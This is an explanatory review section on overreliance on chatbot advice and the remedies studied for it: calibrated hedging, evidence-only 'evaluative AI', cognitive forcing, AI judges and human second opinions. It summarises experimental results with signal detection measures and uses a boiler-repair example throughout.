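A good remedy for overreliance improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, d′). Many remedies mostly make people less willing to accept any answer, which raises the criterion (c). This extra doubt is useful when a chatbot is often wrong, but it leads people to reject good advice from a reliable one. Yazan and colleagues point out that rejecting correct AI advice can be as harmful as overreliance, although researchers have studied it less.

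### Matching the hedges to the chance of error

Linguistic calibration means making a chatbot's wording match how often its answers are right, so that "probably" goes with answers that are probably correct. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a system that does this by rewriting an answer after a model has produced it:

1. **Estimate the confidence.** The most successful version asks the model the same question 20 times and groups the answers by meaning. If 18 of the 20 agree, the confidence is 0.9.
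2. **Correct the estimate.** The system has already compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers, and uses the result to adjust the new figure.
3. **Look up suitable phrases.** A prepared list links each hedging phrase to the range of probabilities that readers take it to express. The system picks the five phrases that best fit the corrected confidence.
4. **Rewrite the answer.** A language model rewords the answer with those phrases as a guide and keeps the content.

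The correction in step 2 uses a standard formula called Platt scaling:

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(confidence) + b)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The system learns w and b from the questions with known answers. For example, if w is 0.5 and b is −0.5, a confidence of 0.9 becomes about 0.65, and "the boiler needs replacing" might become "the boiler more likely than not needs replacing".

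Yeh and colleagues tested the system on five open models and three sets of questions. With the repeated-question method, it cut the calibration error of the models' wording by 45% to 59%. The reduction was 30% to 62% when the system learned its correction on one set of questions and applied it to another. It also did better than telling a model to hedge. Three small language models judged how confident each answer sounded, and the researchers had compared these models' ratings with human ratings. Nobody tested whether people made better decisions with the rewritten answers.

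Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better discrimination. As long as w is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that had a higher confidence score than a right one will still have a higher score after the correction. The system can therefore convey more of the information in a model's confidence scores to readers, but it can't add to that information. This may still help, since matched wording improved readers' discrimination in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation.

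Zhu and colleagues' hedging test was less encouraging. Hedging only the least confident answers worked no better than hedging all of them, probably because the models were often confident when they were wrong. But the raters were again language models, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used human raters.

Asking every question 20 times also takes a lot of computing, and users may not welcome the result. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

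### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

A chatbot could also leave out the directive. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which Miller calls "recommend and defend". For example, a system for examining skin lesions would present several plausible conditions, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single diagnosis. A chatbot asked about the boiler would give the arguments for and against both repair and replacement.

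Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who had to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A statistical model calculated how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against a price:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | any other price)]

A positive weight supports the price and a negative one counts against it. If 60% of expensive houses are new but only 20% of the others are, then being new has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favor of a "high" price.

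One group saw the model's verdict and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the verdict. A third group saw the evidence on all three prices but no verdict. The model was wrong about half of the houses. The last two rows of the table come from applying the signal detection formulas to the average rates.

| | Verdict with its evidence | Same evidence, verdict hidden | Evidence on every option |
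|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.78 | −0.16 | −0.39 |

Showing people evidence on every option works better than most remedies. It made people less inclined to agree with the model, but they got better at telling when it was right and took no longer to finish the task. Hiding the model's verdict without giving evidence on the other options mostly made people disagree more, perhaps because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was meant to support.

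However, people also missed more good advice, as their disagreement with right verdicts rose from 17.8% to 24.4%. At these rates, showing people evidence on every option would make them less accurate than showing them a verdict once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who avoids one wrong price may still choose another wrong one. The evidence could also mislead people. In a follow-up experiment, the evidence about one expensive house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on every option chose medium.

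A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 participants in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

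| Help from the AI | Score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score could be due to chance, but the differences in time between the groups with and without evidence were significant. The last row is closest to Miller's proposal, and only 63% of that group opened all the evidence. They also seem to have thought less about the cases themselves. When asked how they had decided, 55% mentioned at least one fact about the people they were judging, compared with 92% of those who had no AI.

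The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Le and colleagues' figures suggest that withholding the verdict stops helping at about the accuracy of Kornowicz's AI, which was right in 15 of his 20 cases. Le and colleagues' participants, unlike his, also didn't have to press a separate button to see each side of the evidence. Neither experiment used a chatbot. A chatbot would have to choose the options as well as the evidence, and could still leave out the cheap repair.

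### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing changes the user's task instead of the answer. It comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). People looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace with something lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, and was right for about 75% of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or ask to see the suggestion.

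When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. It raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% among people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion.

Forcing made almost no difference across all the meals. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. On the same rough figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, which could be due to chance, and c rose from about −0.5 to −0.2. Zhu and colleagues give a less favourable summary of the research on forcing, saying that it reduces overreliance without making reliance more appropriate.

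People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer who chose a design by user ratings could easily pick one that protects users less. On average, forcing helped more when people had a high need for cognition, meaning they already enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing methods made people defer to AI more. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop paying attention to warnings when they see too many.

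Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-assisted writing in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. 214 people reviewed five plans and drafts from GPT-4o, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, and another had to work out what would happen if a step changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

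People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who considered what-if changes accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore holds only in comparison with the what-if exercise. Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, though it had the worst results.

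A further analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses two of the raw results. It reports the opposite ranking of the groups, with the assumptions group giving the least accurate feedback, and it finds that people did better on faulty drafts than on sound ones. The analysis may have scored right answers as wrong.

Forcing is meant to make people put in effort they don't volunteer. Payment can do the same, although in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* it didn't restore people's willingness to suspend judgment. Easy access to evidence may be a gentler way to encourage checking. Warren and colleagues' participants said the evidence documents were the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, so adding reasons to an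 answer can discourage people from checking the evidence.

### Second opinions

After studying consultants, Randazzo and colleagues recommend using AI judges to criticise other systems' answers and raise counterpoints, according to Walsh. They also suggest asking the chatbot for neutral, academic replies. An AI judge can review far more answers than employees have time for, but persuasive reasons can sway it too.

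Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read images as well as text. Each model received an image, such as a chart or medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers presented the same answers alone, with a plain explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or with an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

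| Added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |

The rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain explanation and by 12.5 points with deliberate persuasion. Arguments with stronger rhetoric were no more misleading than milder ones. The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear change, so explanations mostly made them readier to accept any answer, as Theta's explanations did with people in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The judges also accepted more right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that its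 judge was missing more errors.

The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text that didn't address the particular answer made the judges slightly more likely to reject that answer. Knowing the subject did not fully protect the judges from persuasive arguments. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, such arguments cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

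Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so a company's choice of judge matters. Telling judges to decide conservatively also raised their rejection of wrong answers, by 25% compared with persuasive arguments alone, though it helped some judges greatly and one not at all. Having judges answer the question first, a form of cognitive forcing, raised rejection by 13%.

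A company could avoid the shift by hiding the explanation from the judge, but the judges missed more than half of the wrong answers even without explanations. They also had only the image to consult. Zhu and colleagues had modest success using a stronger model as a fact-checker, which suggests that a judge needs better information than the chatbot had.

The same precaution can work with human checkers. *Beyond AI advice* analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI answer a question separately, and a second person decides between them if they disagree. Nobody sees the AI's answer before giving their own, so its wording can't influence them. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and there are two possible answers, then

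accuracy = h·a + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)·a

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With h at 0.7 and a at 0.8, accuracy is about 83%. If one person instead saw the AI's advice and responded as participants without explanations did in Schemmer and colleagues' study, accuracy would be about 73%, lower than the AI's own.

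The second person would have to settle 38% of the cases in this example, which would be expensive. The formula also assumes that people and AI make unrelated mistakes, but they may all fall for the same tempting wrong answer. Under this procedure, the homeowner would ask an engineer to diagnose the boiler before mentioning the chatbot's recommendation, and would call another engineer only if the first one and the chatbot disagreed.

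Tools that let users check an answer themselves have smaller drawbacks, but in Liao and Sundar's experiment they reduced trust only among people who used them.

### Developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how their models should express confidence. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

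OpenAI's ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose a confident right answer scores 4, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. The model should then answer confidently if it is more than 50% likely to be right and otherwise say nothing, so it never has a reason to hedge. Hedging is the best choice only if a confident mistake is much worse than a hedged one. If the scores are instead 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, the model should hedge when its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. A confident mistake about a drug dose deserves a heavier penalty than one about a film, so the right amount of hedging varies with the subject.

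Rules of this kind are hard for models to follow. Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedges don't keep the same meaning from one subject to another, and Pradhan and colleagues found that the models they tested differed widely in how readily they took sides. Balance isn't always the right aim either, since withholding a verdict suits a question about student debt better than one about whether a boiler is safe.

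### When a firm answer is better

When a chatbot hedges a correct answer, people who can't check it have a reason to ignore good advice, as they did with impersonal hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Vague advice can also leave someone in danger, like the woman in van Nuenen's study whose partner tracked her location.

When the evidence is strong, a firm answer can be both accurate and persuasive, as GPT-4o's arguments against conspiracy theories were in Costello and colleagues' experiments. If an engineer has already found a crack in the heat exchanger, "replace it" is a better answer than a balanced list of options, and it saves the homeowner from weighing a repair that won't work.

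Urgency can justify a firm directive even when the evidence is weak. Suppose the homeowner writes that the boiler's flame has turned yellow and that everyone in the house has a headache, both possible signs of carbon monoxide. Leaving the house is the better choice if

p > C / (C + L)

where p is the probability of carbon monoxide, C is the cost of leaving for nothing and L is the cost of staying if the gas is there. If staying would be 99 times as costly as a false alarm, a probability above 1% is enough. The chatbot should tell the homeowner to get everyone outside and call the gas emergency line, although a harmless explanation may be more likely.

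The chatbot can do this without overstating the danger. "Get everyone out now. It may turn out to be nothing, but carbon monoxide can kill you before you notice it" is a firm directive that is honest about the uncertainty. In the original question, about a boiler that has broken down twice, the user has time for a cheap check before an expensive purchase. A firm directive suits that case too, as long as it is to have an engineer find the fault first.
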